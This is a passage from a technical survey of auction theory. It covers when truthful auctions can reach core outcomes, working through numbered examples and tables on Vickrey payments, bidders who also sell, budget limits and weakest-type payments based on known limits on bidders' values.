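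Markakis and Tsikiridis's auction sells only to bidders in the efficient allocation. Goel and colleagues' lower bound for such auctions therefore applies, and makes the logarithmic factor the best possible for this type, up to a constant. Auctions designed for text and image ads can do better because they sometimes sell to an image that is worth less than the text ads. The guarantees that follow from the proofs, for one image and k text ads, are:

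| Number of text ads | Deterministic auction for text and images | Randomised auction for text and images | General auction of Markakis and Tsikiridis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 14.4 |

A smaller factor means a higher revenue guarantee. With ten text ads, for example, the general auction guarantees a third of the smallest core revenue, and the deterministic auction for text and images guarantees just over half.

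Micali and Valiant's randomised auction also covers bidders who have different values for many packages. Its target is at least as high as the smallest core revenue, so it gives a logarithmic core-competitive factor for them too. *Design and Analysis of Auction Mechanisms* (Tsikiridis, 2023) describes work on core-competitive auctions as still scarce. It leaves open whether Markakis and Tsikiridis's approach extends to bidders with different values for many packages, and which other special cases allow a better than logarithmic factor.

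### Core revenue without core outcomes

An inefficient outcome is never in the core. When the text ads are worth 3 and 7 and the image is worth 9, the image wins and pays 7. The two text advertisers could offer the seller 8 for space that is worth 10 to them, and both they and the seller would gain. The seller can see this opportunity because the bids are truthful. If bidders expected the seller to accept such offers, they would no longer have a reason to bid truthfully.

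Even an efficient outcome of these auctions can be outside the core. In the licence example, the winners pay $1.09 billion in total for licences that the losing bidder would buy for $2 billion.

Prasad and colleagues object that this line of work sacrifices efficiency, which was one of the main reasons for wanting core-selecting auctions. The loss can be large. With ten text ads worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, the deterministic auction gives the space to an image worth 1.6, although the text ads are together worth 2.9.

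The case for accepting this loss of efficiency is that a truthful core-competitive auction guarantees its revenue at every profile of true values. The guarantee doesn't depend on predicting how bidders will behave, because each bidder has a best bid whatever its rivals bid. A core-selecting rule guarantees core revenue only for the reported values, and in some equilibria the seller earns nothing.

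This argument is strongest for advertising, where auctions follow one another rapidly and Goel and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect bidders to reach an equilibrium in each one. Each sale is also small, so a seller who cares about total revenue can accept a random result in any one sale. A government selling spectrum once has less reason to accept unsold licences or a random winner, and efficiency is often its stated aim.

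Even in advertising, some researchers prefer core pricing. *Fast Core Pricing for Rich Advertising Auctions* (Hartline, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that computes core prices quickly enough for real-time sales. In experiments using Microsoft's Bing advertising platform, core pricing raised almost 100% more revenue on average than the Vickrey rule, and almost 20% more than the generalised second-price auction, a standard format in which an advertiser's price depends on the next-highest bid. But core pricing is not truthful, so how much of this gain a seller would keep depends on how much advertisers lower their bids in response.

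## 2009–2025: Bidders who also sell, and bidders with budgets

So far, one seller has owned everything on offer, and each bidder could pay as much as the items were worth to it. In such a sale, a truthful core-selecting rule is possible if every bidder regards the items as substitutes. The conditions for such a rule change when bidders own goods that others want, or when they have limited budgets.

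### Goods that come in quantities

Milgrom and Strulovici (2009), in *Substitute goods, auctions, and equilibrium*, distinguish two definitions of substitutes when a seller offers many units of the same good. Goods are weak substitutes if, when all units of a type have the same price, raising the price of one type never lowers demand for another. They are strong substitutes if the condition still holds when every unit has its own price, so units of the same type must also be substitutes for each other.

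The earlier network licence example shows the difference. The firm can get the 20 units of capacity it needs, worth 1 each, from licences A and B together or from C alone. Suppose A and B are two units of one type, the small licence. If either small licences or C become more expensive, the firm may switch to the other type, so the two types are weak substitutes. They are not strong substitutes, because the firm drops B when only A becomes more expensive. With two rivals who value a small licence at 7 and 6, and a third who values C at 9, Vickrey revenue is 14, which is 4 too low for the core.

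Milgrom and Strulovici prove that when goods come in whole units, weak substitutes are not enough to guarantee that the Vickrey outcome is in the core. A valuation is concave if an equal mix of two packages is worth at least the average of their values. If one bidder has a concave valuation that meets only the weak condition, and there are enough other bidders, then the Vickrey outcome is outside the core for some simple valuations of the others.

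The problem disappears if the seller can divide the goods. Suppose the government can sell any fraction of a licence, and values shrink in proportion. The firm still gets C, and its rivals get the small licences. But if the rival with a value of 7 left, the firm could take the small licence left over and half of C, leaving the other half for the rival who wants it. The total value would be 20 + 6 + 4.5 = 30.5, compared with 29 if licences could only be sold whole. The Vickrey payment of the rival with a value of 7 therefore rises from 3 to 4.5. The rival with a value of 6 now pays 4.5 instead of 2, and the firm still pays 9. Revenue is now 18, and the outcome is in the core.

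Milgrom and Strulovici prove that, in an ordinary sale of divisible goods, the Vickrey outcome is in the core whenever all valuations are concave and the goods are weak substitutes for every bidder. Rostek and Yoder (2025) note in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection* that the substitutes condition is also necessary, in the sense that a seller who cannot rule out valuations that violate it cannot guarantee that the Vickrey outcome is in the core.

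### The core when bidders can trade with each other

In its 2016–17 auction, the US Federal Communications Commission bought spectrum from television stations and resold it to companies that valued it more. Rostek and Yoder study auctions of this kind, in which a bidder may buy some goods and sell others. They treat a sale as a negative purchase and measure each bidder's value relative to what it already owns, so making no trade is worth zero. For each good, the bidders' purchases minus their sales must equal the fixed quantity the seller offers.

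A group without the seller may now gain by exchanging goods its members already own. The core therefore requires every group of bidders to receive at least the value it could create through such exchanges, in addition to the usual conditions for groups that include the seller.

The core also requires that the seller not lose money. Vickrey payments always meet this condition in an ordinary sale, but they may not when bidders also sell, as with Vickrey's subsidised marketing agency. Rostek and Yoder therefore define a weaker standard, the bidder-core, which drops only this condition. It suits a government buying goods, which expects to spend money but still wants to know whether some of the bidders would have offered it a better deal.

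Only a group that includes the seller can object to the Vickrey outcome. For a group of k bidders without the seller, the proof uses k copies of the whole market. Each copy leaves out a different member of the group, and the k bidders left out trade among themselves. The total value is the sum of w(N without i) over the group's members, plus what the group can create alone. This total is at most k × w(N), because with concave valuations no allocation across the copies is worth more than repeating the efficient one in each. The group can therefore create at most the sum of w(N) − w(N without i) over its members, which is what they receive under the Vickrey rule.

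### A failure with only one good

The Vickrey outcome can be outside the core even with a single good, where there are no complements. In an example by Rostek and Yoder, a seller offers one unit of a divisible good. Bidders 1 and 2 each value a quantity q at 4q − q²/2, so their marginal value is 4 − q. Bidder 3 values it at 2q − q²/2, so its marginal value is 2 − q.

An efficient allocation makes these marginal values equal. They all equal 3 when bidders 1 and 2 each buy one unit and bidder 3 sells one. The total value is then 3.5 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 4.5. Removing any one bidder would reduce it to 3.75, so each has a Vickrey payoff of 0.75.

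| Participant | Trade | Value of the trade | Vickrey payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | Buys 1 unit | 3.5 | Pays 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Bidder 2 | Buys 1 unit | 3.5 | Pays 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Bidder 3 | Sells 1 unit | −2.5 | Receives 3.25 | 0.75 |
| Seller | Supplies 1 unit | 0 | Receives 2.25 net | 2.25 |

The seller and bidder 1 together receive 3, but they would create 3.5 if they left and bidder 1 took the seller's unit. At a price of 2.5, for example, the seller would get 2.5 instead of 2.25, and bidder 1 would get 1 instead of 0.75. The outcome is therefore outside both the core and the bidder-core.

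The shortfall of 0.5 arises because the seller buys a unit from bidder 3 for 3.25 and resells it to bidder 2 for 2.75. The underlying cause is that a bidder who buys and a bidder who sells complement each other. Bidder 2 adds only 0.25 to the value that the seller and bidder 1 can create, but adds 0.75 if bidder 3 also supplies a unit. Excluding bidder 3 would lower the total value from 4.5 to 3.75 but raise the seller's revenue from 2.25 to 3.25.

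If every unit in this market traded at the market-clearing price of 3, the outcome would be in the core, because each bidder would have a payoff of 0.5, the seller would have 3, and no group could do better. But a truthful rule has to give each bidder its Vickrey payoff of 0.75. Rostek and Yoder extend Goeree and Lien's theorem to auctions of this kind, so it does not help to require only that truthful bidding be a Bayesian equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy.

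### Complements that cause no problem

The opposite can also happen. Another of Rostek and Yoder's examples has two goods, which could be spectrum in Los Angeles and in Chicago, and the seller offers one unit of each. If a bidder gets quantities a and b, its value is

- a + b − (a² − ab + b²)/2 for bidder 1, and
- a + b − (a² + ab + b²)/4 for bidders 2 and 3.

The goods are complements for bidder 1, because more spectrum in one city raises the marginal value of spectrum in the other, but they are substitutes for bidders 2 and 3. Even so, the Vickrey outcome is in the core.

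The reason becomes clear if we describe a purchase by its average quantity, t = (a + b)/2, and its imbalance, s = (a − b)/2. The values become

- 2t − t²/2 − 3s²/2 for bidder 1, and
- 2t − 3t²/4 − s²/4 for bidders 2 and 3.

Every bidder's value now has two parts, one that depends on how much spectrum it gets and one that depends on how unevenly that spectrum is split between the cities. The seller's supply is balanced and every bidder prefers balance, so the efficient allocation gives each bidder equal amounts in both cities. Bidder 1 gets 3/7 of a unit in each city, and each of the others gets 2/7 in each city. The auction works like an ordinary sale of one good, a matched pair of licences, in which everyone is a buyer.

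| Group | Value it can create | Its payoffs at Vickrey payments |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and bidder 1 | 1.500 | 1.614 |
| Seller and bidder 2 | 1.250 | 1.539 |
| Seller, bidders 1 and 2 | 1.700 | 1.700 |
| Seller, bidders 2 and 3 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Everyone | 1.786 | 1.786 |

Bidder 3 is identical to bidder 2, so the same figures apply when it takes bidder 2's place. The bidders cannot gain by trading without the seller, because all three start with the same marginal values.

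### How similar the bidders must be

Rostek and Yoder generalise this idea. Suppose any purchase or sale can be built from a set of packages, with as many packages as there are goods. A package may be a swap, such as one unit in Los Angeles for one in Chicago. If the packages are substitutes for every bidder, and the efficient allocation never makes any bidder a net seller of a package no matter which bidders take part, the Vickrey outcome is always in the bidder-core. In an ordinary sale, bidders cannot sell, so the packages can be the goods themselves and the condition reduces to the usual one that the goods are substitutes for every bidder.

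Their second theorem gives conditions on the bidders' valuations that guarantee a core outcome for every set of participants:

- Before the auction, all bidders have the same marginal value for each good.
- All bidders have similar substitution patterns. A bidder's substitution pattern is the matrix that shows how its marginal value for each good changes as it gets more of any good. "Similar" means that these matrices commute, so multiplying two of them gives the same result in either order.

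When the matrices commute, the same set of packages splits every bidder's value into separate parts, as average quantity and imbalance did in the example. When initial marginal values are equal, no bidder has a reason to sell a package to another before the auction. If the seller then supplies more of a package, its marginal value must fall for everyone, so everyone buys some. The Vickrey outcome stays in the bidder-core even if these conditions fail by a small enough amount.

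The one-good example violates the first condition because the initial marginal values are 4, 4 and 2. A third example violates only the second condition. Three bidders have equal initial marginal values, two goods are substitutes for all of them, and the seller offers one unit of the first good and none of the second. Once the bidders have bought the first good, it is efficient for bidder 3 to sell about 0.07 units of the second. The seller subsidises this trade, and the seller and bidder 1 would do better on their own, though by less than 0.001 in a market that creates a total value of about 9.9.

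Limited differences among bidders are also necessary, but only for a guarantee that covers many possible auctions. Rostek and Yoder prove that whenever two bidders have different initial marginal values, the seller could offer some quantity for which the Vickrey outcome is outside the bidder-core for some set of participants. They also prove that, for any valuations and any quantity on offer, some initial distribution of the goods leads to the same failure. For quadratic valuations like those in the examples, sufficiently different substitution patterns cause a failure at some quantity even if initial marginal values are equal. This result requires substitution patterns to do more than fail to commute, so the necessary and sufficient conditions do not quite match.

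The Vickrey outcome of a particular auction can be in the core even if the bidders differ. This would happen in the one-good example if the seller offered 3 units instead of 1, although bidder 3 would still sell a third of a unit. The subsidy for that trade would be small compared with the seller's earnings from its own supply. If the seller offered nothing, the bidders would still trade, and the seller would lose about 0.67.

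The purpose of an auction therefore affects whether a truthful core rule is possible. If bidders can trade cheaply before the auction, their marginal values should already be close, and most of the auction's gains come from the seller's new supply. Rostek and Yoder cite Australia's water rights as an example where trading costs are low enough for this, whereas legal restrictions in the United States make trade prohibitively expensive. An auction meant to correct a badly inefficient distribution, such as the 2016–17 spectrum auction, is much less likely to reach the core.

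Parts of that spectrum auction used a uniform price, under which every unit trades at the market-clearing price. The seller then subsidises no trades, but bidders have a reason to shade their bids, and the allocation is generally inefficient. Rostek and Yoder compare average revenue when N bidders have values of the form θq − q²/2, with θ drawn independently for each bidder, and the seller offers a quantity Q. The Vickrey rule earns more when

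variance of θ < Q² / ((N − 1)(N − 2)).

With one unit for sale, the limit is 1/2 for three bidders and 1/12 for five. So the Vickrey rule does better on revenue when bidders are alike, which is also when its outcome is likely to be in the core.

### How a spending limit breaks the Vickrey rule

The proof that truthful bidding is optimal under the Vickrey rule assumes that a bidder can pay any price up to its value. Suppose a bidder wants one item, values A at 10 and B at 5, and can spend at most 4. One rival wants only A and another wants only B. The bidder's Vickrey price for each item is then the bid of the rival who wants that item.

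| Rival bids for A and B | Best affordable purchase | Reports that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | A at 3, for a payoff of 7 | Value of A more than 3 above value of B |
| 5 and 3 | B at 3, for a payoff of 2 | Value of A less than 2 above value of B |

No report of values is best in both cases. If the bidder reports its true values of 10 for A and 5 for B, it gets a payoff of 7 in the first case, but in the second it wins A at a price of 5, which exceeds its budget of 4. If it lowers both reports to 4, it does well in the second case, but in the first it gets B for nothing and a payoff of only 5.

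Asking bidders for their budgets as well as their values does not solve the problem. Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl (2022) prove in *Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers* that no truthful rule can give a core outcome for every set of values and hard budget limits, even in the assignment market, where each bidder wants one item and each item has its own seller.

The proof uses two items and three bidders, each of whom values either item at 10 and has a budget of 1. Two bidders must win at a price of 1, which gives each a payoff of 9, and the third gets nothing. Suppose the losing bidder claims a budget of 2. It must now win, because otherwise it could offer a seller slightly more than 1. The other item goes to one of the bidders with a budget of 1. Both prices must still be 1, because if either were lower, the remaining bidder would offer more, and if the price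 of the liar's item were higher, the liar would rather buy the other one. The liar pays 1, which it can afford, and gains 9.

Choosing the winners by lottery would not remove this incentive, since an honest bidder would then expect a payoff of 6. But lying is risky too, because if all three bidders claimed a budget of 2, the price would rise to 2 and none of them could pay.

With one seller for both items, the core conditions are weaker and allow a bidder with a budget of 2 to pay more than 1, but the impossibility still holds. When the others have budgets of 1, a bidder that reports any budget above 1 must win. It could report a budget just above 1, so a truthful rule cannot charge it more than 1. It cannot pay less than 1 in the core, because the losing bidder would offer more. The price is therefore 1 again, and a loser with a true budget of 1 gains by reporting 2.

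This result differs from the positive theorem about bidders whose willingness to pay depends on how much money they have left. For those bidders, a small change in price has only a small effect on their payoff. With a hard budget limit of 1, a bidder who gains 9 by buying at a price of 1 cannot buy at any higher price.

### Core outcomes that waste value

Budget limits also mean that a core outcome can be inefficient. In an example by Batziou and colleagues, two bidders value a single item at 6 and 10, and each has a budget of 1. Either bidder can win at a price of 1, and both outcomes are in the core. The bidder with the higher value cannot outbid the other, so the item may go to the bidder who values it at 6. A rule that always chose the bidder with the higher reported value would give that bidder a reason to report more than 10.

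Batziou and colleagues describe an ascending auction that always finds a core outcome if bidders report honestly which items they want at each set of prices. When a price rises beyond the budget of a bidder who wants the item, the auctioneer may return to the previous prices and bar that bidder from the item. Sometimes there is a choice of whom to bar:

| Bidder | Value of A | Value of B | Budget |
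|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

At prices of 3 for A and 1 for B, bidders 1 and 2 have reached their budget limits, and bidder 3 would take either item. If the auctioneer bars bidder 1, bidder 3 gets A and bidder 2 gets B, for a total value of 16. If the auctioneer bars bidder 2, bidder 1 gets A and bidder 3 gets B, for a total value of 13. Both outcomes are in the core. Without budget limits, bidders 1 and 2 would have won, for a total value of 21.

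If the auctioneer never faces such a choice, the auction finds the core outcome with the highest total value. An earlier condition, called general position, guarantees this and also makes honest reports optimal. It implies that no two bidders reach their budget limits at the same time, which rules out bidders with equal budgets. An auctioneer usually cannot know in advance whether the condition holds.

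Even an auctioneer who knew every value and budget might be unable to work out the right outcome. Batziou and colleagues prove that finding the core outcome with the highest total value is NP-complete when bidders have budgets, though it is easy when they don't. NP-complete means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. According to *Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers* (2018), when bidders want packages and may both buy and sell, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. The paper suggests that outcomes stable only against small groups might be good enough in practice.

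## 1998–2026: Using known limits on bidders' values

Known limits on bidders' values make a truthful core-selecting rule easier to find, whereas spending limits make it harder. The direct proof of impossibility relies on bidders reporting low values. If the seller knows that true values can't be that low, it can reject those reports and charge more without giving bidders a reason to lie.

Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, proved that a generalised Vickrey rule earns the most that any efficient auction can earn in a Bayesian equilibrium. Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2023), in *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information*, adapted this rule to sellers who know which valuations are possible but not how likely each one is. In their version, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

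### Replacing an absent bidder with its weakest type

The Vickrey rule compares the total value with a bidder present to the total value without it. The adapted rule replaces the absent bidder with its weakest type, which is the valuation, among those the seller considers possible for that bidder, that adds least to the total value. Bidder i pays

pᵢ = (smallest w(N) over i's possible valuations) − (sum of vⱼ(xⱼ*) over all bidders j other than i),

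where the other bidders' reports stay fixed.

Suppose the seller knows that local 1's value is at least 4 and local 2's is at least 5. Their actual values are 6 and 7, and the global bidder's is 9. Local 1's weakest type, with a value of 4, would still win alongside local 2, for a total value of 4 + 7 = 11. Local 1 therefore pays 11 − 7 = 4, compared with a Vickrey payment of 2. Local 2 pays (6 + 5) − 6 = 5, compared with 3. The payments total 9, the global bidder's value, so they are in the core.

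A known lower limit on a bidder's value changes the payment only if the limit is high enough. If the seller knew only that local 1's value was at least 1, the weakest type, with a value of 1, would lose to the global bidder. The total value would be 9, the same as without local 1, so the payment would still be 2.

The weakest-type rule is truthful because it is a Groves rule, in which the first term depends only on the other bidders' reports. An honest bidder never pays more than its value if the seller considers its true valuation possible. Its payoff is how much more it adds to the total value than its weakest type would. If a valuation of zero is possible, this is the Vickrey payoff. If the seller knows the valuation exactly, the bidder pays its full value.

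No other truthful and efficient rule can charge any bidder more, at any profile. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) state this result in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* for domains in which each bidder's possible valuations have no gaps, given the other bidders' reports. By the uniqueness theorem, any such rule is a Groves rule and gives bidder i a payoff of w(N) − hᵢ. Bidder i's weakest type must not lose money by taking part, so hᵢ cannot exceed the smallest possible w(N).

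The seller uses the weakest type only to calculate a price, so that type cannot win an item. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 each want one item. Bidder 1 values either A or B at 10, and bidder 2 values A at 5 and B at 4. The efficient allocation gives B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2. If the seller knows that bidder 1 values A at 7 or more, bidder 1's weakest type values A at 7 and B at zero. With that type in place of bidder 1, the highest total value is 7 + 4 = 11, so bidder 1 pays 11 − 5 = 6 for B. If the seller had instead entered a fake bidder who valued A at 7, that bidder would have taken A from bidder 2.

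The limits on one bidder's value can also depend on what the others report. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a landowner selling mineral rights, who does not know what is in the ground but expects the bids to be either all high or all low. High bids from the others then raise the lower limit on the remaining bidder's value. This bidder still has no reason to lie, because its own report does not affect its limit.

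### How high the global bidder's value can go

Suppose the global bidder's value cannot exceed 9 and the locals' lower limits are still 4 and 5. If ties go to the locals, they always win. Even local 1's weakest type would win, because 4 plus local 2's value is at least 9. Local 1 therefore always pays 4, and by the same reasoning local 2 always pays 5. The total of 9 always covers the global bidder's value, so the rule is both truthful and core-selecting on this domain. The Vickrey rule is not core-selecting there.

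If the global bidder's value can be higher, the lower limits may not be enough. With the locals' values at 6 and 7, the payments are:

| Global bidder's value | Vickrey payments | Weakest-type payments | Weakest-type total | Smallest core total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 | 11 | 12 |

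When the global bidder's value is 12, the direct proof works again. The limits allow local 1 to report just above 5 and local 2 just above 6, and either report would win. A truthful rule can therefore charge them at most 5 and 6, a total of 11, but the core requires them to pay at least 12. So no rule can be both truthful and core-selecting on a domain where the global bidder's value can reach 12.

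The boundary is 9, the sum of the two lower limits. If the global bidder's value were 9.1, the locals would still pay only 4 and 5. The seller therefore needs to know that the locals' values are not too low and that the global bidder's value is not too high.

### One profile or the whole domain

In *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, Prasad and colleagues generalise the impossibility result to sellers with this kind of knowledge. They prove that, on a closed and convex domain, no truthful core-selecting auction exists if the weakest-type payments at a given profile of true values are outside the core. If those payments are in the core, a truthful auction can produce them and may also be able to produce lower core payments.

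Core conditions set minimum payments, and no truthful and efficient rule charges more than the weakest-type payments. If the weakest-type payments fall below those minimums at even one profile of values, no truthful rule can satisfy the core conditions at that profile.

The positive half is easier to misread, because it guarantees a core outcome only at the profile in question. If the global bidder's value can reach 12, the weakest-type payments are still in the core at the profile 6, 7 and 9, but they are outside it at 6, 7 and 12, so no truthful rule is core-selecting on the whole domain. In their introduction, Prasad and colleagues say that truthful core-selecting auctions exist in the positive case, without this qualification. Their argument implies that such an auction exists on a closed and convex domain exactly when the weakest-type payments are in the core at every profile.

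They also give a payoff test for a single profile. The weakest-type payments are in the core if no group of bidders has a combined payoff greater than the value that would be lost if the whole group left. At 6, 7 and 9, the two locals have payoffs of 2 each, or 4 together, and their departure would lower the total value by 4, from 13 to 9, so the condition just holds. At 6, 7 and 12, they have payoffs of 1 each, or 2 together, but their departure would lower the total by only 1, so the condition fails.

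### Which payments can be lower

The theorem's description of the lower core payments contains an error. The weakest-type payments meet some groups' core conditions exactly. According to the theorem, the payments of winners in any other group that shares no members with these groups can fall by up to the slack in that group's own core condition.

When the bidders' values are 6, 7 and 9, the condition for the group containing only the global bidder holds exactly, because the locals pay 9 in total and the global bidder would pay 9. The group containing only local 1 has no members in common with that group. Its condition concerns what local 2 pays, and it has a slack of 5, because local 2 pays 5 for B and local 1 has no use for B. According to the theorem, local 1's payment could then fall from 4 to 3. But the locals would then pay only 8 in total, and the global bidder would offer 9.

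Read literally, the theorem has the opposite problem, since it implies that no payment could ever fall. The condition for the group of all bidders requires only that zero be at least zero, so it always holds with equality, and every other group shares members with this one. The conference version that Prasad and colleagues published in March 2026 has the same wording.

The sets appear to be the wrong way round. The payments of the winners outside a group protect the seller from that group's objection, so those payments cannot fall when the group's condition holds exactly. The requirement should be that, for every group, the reductions for winners outside it total no more than its slack. At 6, 7 and 9, this rules out any reduction. If the global bidder's value is 5, the locals' total of 9 leaves a slack of 4, so local 1's payment could fall from 4 to 2.

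A truthful auction can produce this lower payment by charging local 1 an amount halfway between its Vickrey payment and its weakest-type payment. When the values are 6, 7 and 5, the Vickrey payment is 0 and the weakest-type payment is 4, so local 1 pays 2. But when the values are 6, 7 and 9, the Vickrey payment rises to 2 and the weakest-type payment is still 4, so local 1 pays 3. Local 2 pays 5, so the total is 8, which is outside the core.

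Some lower payments do keep truthful bidding optimal on the whole domain. If the global bidder's value never exceeds 9, the seller can charge local 1 four ninths of the global bidder's bid and local 2 the other five ninths. The locals always win and cannot affect their own prices, and the global bidder always loses. The payments add up to the global bidder's bid, which is the smallest total in the core. On this domain, the seller can choose among many truthful core-selecting rules, from this one up to the fixed prices of 4 and 5.

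### When the possible values have gaps

The theorem does not extend to domains with gaps between possible values. Suppose the global bidder's value is 9, local 1's is either 1 or 6, and local 2's is either 1 or 7. When the locals' values are 6 and 7, they win, and their weakest-type payments are 2 and 3 because either local would lose with a value of 1. The seller can instead charge them 4 and 5. A local who reports 1 loses, so neither gains by lying. If either local's value is 1, the global bidder wins and can pay the locals' combined bids. This rule is truthful and core-selecting even though the weakest-type payments are outside the core.

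Gaps are common in practice. Prasad and colleagues mention a seller who knows that a developer will bid at least $10 million for rights in either San Francisco or New York, but not in both. In a smaller example, bidder 1 wants either A or B and values the one it wants at 4 or more. One rival values A at 1 and another values B at 3. If bidder 1 wants A, its Vickrey payment is 1. Its weakest type wants B and values it at 4. The total value is then 5, so the weakest-type payment is 5 − 3 = 2. The seller can do better by charging 4 for whichever item bidder 1 wants.

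To find the highest truthful payments in general, the seller starts with the weakest type in each separate part of the domain. It then lowers a payment if a bidder from one part could gain by claiming to belong to another. Suppose that in the same example bidder 1 might value A at 4 and B at 5, and can still win only one item. Bidder 1 should get A, since 4 + 3 is more than 5 + 1. But if both items cost 4, it would gain 1 by claiming to belong to the part that wins B, so the price of A must fall to 3.

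Prasad and colleagues show that these adjustments are shortest paths in a network whose points are the separate parts of the domain. The resulting payments are the highest that any truthful and efficient rule can charge at each profile. A truthful core-selecting rule therefore exists on a domain with gaps exactly when these payments are always in the core. How to compute them quickly in large auctions is still an open question.

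### The smallest core payments above the weakest-type payments

If the weakest-type payments are outside the core, every core-selecting rule gives at least one bidder a reason to misreport. Prasad and colleagues propose a revised minimum-revenue core, which selects the core payments with the smallest total among those that charge each winner at least its weakest-type payment. As before, minimizing the total payment also minimizes the total gain from misreporting, but each winner's gain is now measured from its weakest-type payment. If the seller has no useful information, the revised version is the same as the original.

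They illustrate this with ten bidders who each want one package:

| Bidders | Package and bid |
|---|---|
| Winners 1, 2 and 3 | A, B and C respectively, at 20 each |
| Three losers | A, B and C respectively, at 10 each |
| Three more losers | AB at 28, AC at 26 and BC at 23 |
| Another loser | ABC at 41 |

The seller knows that bidder 2's value is at least 17 and bidder 3's is at least 15, but knows nothing about bidder 1. The weakest-type-nearest rule picks the payments in the revised minimum-revenue core that are closest to the weakest-type payments.

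| Payments | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Vickrey-nearest | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 |
| Weakest-type | 10 | 17 | 15 | 42 |
| Weakest-type-nearest | 11 | 17 | 15 | 43 |

The weakest-type payments total more than the 41 offered for all three items, but they are still outside the core. Bidders 1 and 2 pay 27 for items that another bidder would buy for 28, and bidders 1 and 3 pay 25 for items that another would buy for 26. Raising bidder 1's payment by 1 removes both objections. Only bidder 1 can then gain by misreporting, and the gain is 1.

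Prasad and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the bidders the seller knows least about must pay most of the increase needed to reach the core. Here that is bidder 1, who pays all of it. Being unknown to the seller is still an advantage overall, since bidder 1 pays 3 less than under the Vickrey-nearest rule, while bidders 2 and 3 together pay 5 more.

### Whether the limits allow the false reports

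By the usual measure, the bidders' total gain from misreporting is 11 under the Vickrey-nearest rule and 1 under the new rule. But the two totals are calculated from different sets of possible misreports, because only the first set includes bidder 2 reporting a value of 10, which the seller knows to be false.

If the seller rejects impossible reports under both rules, the gap is smaller. Under the Vickrey-nearest rule, bidder 1 can still save 4. Bidder 2 cannot report less than 17, so it can lower its payment only from 14 to 13.5, and bidder 3 cannot save anything. The total gain is 4.5 instead of 11. The new payments are still better, but most of the apparent improvement comes from rejecting impossible reports.

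The new rule depends on these rejections. If bidder 2 reported 12, no payment could be both at least 17 and at most 12. If the seller responded by dropping its limit, bidder 2 would have a reason to bid below 17.

In the proof, a winner reports its weakest-type payment as its value for the package it wins, and zero for every other package. The limits may not allow those zeros. If they only set minimums, for single packages or for weighted sums of several, the winner can do equally well by raising its other bids to the point where winning any of those packages would only tie with the result it wants.

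If the limits instead fix a relationship between a bidder's values, the measure can be too high. Suppose bidder 1 wants one item and values A at 12 and B at 6, and the seller knows only that it values A exactly twice as much as B. Bidder 2 also wants one item and values A at 8 and B at 4, while bidder 3 wants only the pair and values it at 9. Bidder 1 wins A and bidder 2 wins B. Their Vickrey payments are 5 and 0, and the Vickrey-nearest rule charges 7 and 2. The revised rule charges the same amounts here, because the seller cannot rule out values of zero.

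By the usual measure, bidder 1 can gain 2, but only by reporting a value of 5 for A and almost nothing for B, which the seller would reject. If it reports less than 8 for A, it must also report less than 4 for B, and the efficient allocation then gives it B instead. If it reports 8 for A and 4 for B, it can still win A and pay 6.5, saving only 0.5. Winning B would not help, because even at B's lowest possible price of 1, its payoff would be 5, the same as from honest bidding. With limits like these, the smallest total payment need not give the smallest total gain.

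### Tests on simulated auctions

Prasad and colleagues tested their rules on 600 simulated auctions with 64 or 128 items and 250, 500 or 1,000 bids. They used a standard generator that imitates several real applications. For each bidder, they created 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 limits. Each limit set a minimum for a weighted sum of the bidder's values for randomly chosen packages. The minimum was a fraction of the true sum, drawn between one half and one.

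More limits reduced the total gain from misreporting, which was always much smaller than under the original minimum-revenue core without limits. Since these limits only set minimums, the false reports behind the new figures were possible. But the figures for the original rules again include reports that the limits would have excluded, so the comparison overstates the effect of the new payments alone.

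Revenue rose more slowly, and with up to eight limits per bidder, the new rules earned little more than the original ones. With 16 limits, they closed nearly half the gap between the original revenue and the total value of the allocation, which is the most any seller could collect.

| Limits per bidder | Auctions where weakest-type payments were in the core but Vickrey payments were not |
|---|---|
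| 1 | 2.00% |
| 2 | 3.02% |
| 4 | 3.36% |
| 8 | 3.69% |
| 16 | 4.18% |

These percentages are low, and they count individual profiles. A truthful core-selecting rule would have to work at every profile the limits allow, and the experiment did not test this. In most of the simulated auctions, such information reduced the incentive to lie but did not remove it.

In another 7.5% of the auctions, Vickrey revenue was zero and the outcome was still in the core, because the winners faced no competition. The original core-selecting rules also raise no revenue in such cases, but the weakest-type rule can, because it does not rely on competition.

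Finding the weakest-type payments takes longer than finding Vickrey payments because the seller has to search for each bidder's weakest type. Prasad and colleagues' method starts with a few allocations and finds the valuation that makes the best of them worth least. It then checks whether another allocation would be worth more at that valuation. If so, it adds that allocation and repeats the search.

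In tests with at most 500 bids, the typical time was 10 to 15 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the Vickrey payments. The slowest case took about 32 minutes, versus 10 for Vickrey. With up to 1,000 bids, the slowest case took more than 13 hours, versus about five and a half. These times would be acceptable for a spectrum sale, where the auctioneer computes the final payments once, but not for advertising auctions that must finish in a fraction of a second.

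### When the limits are wrong

The simulated limits were always correct because Prasad and colleagues derived them from the true values. A real seller might rely on past sales, expert advice or a machine-learning model, and any of these can be wrong.

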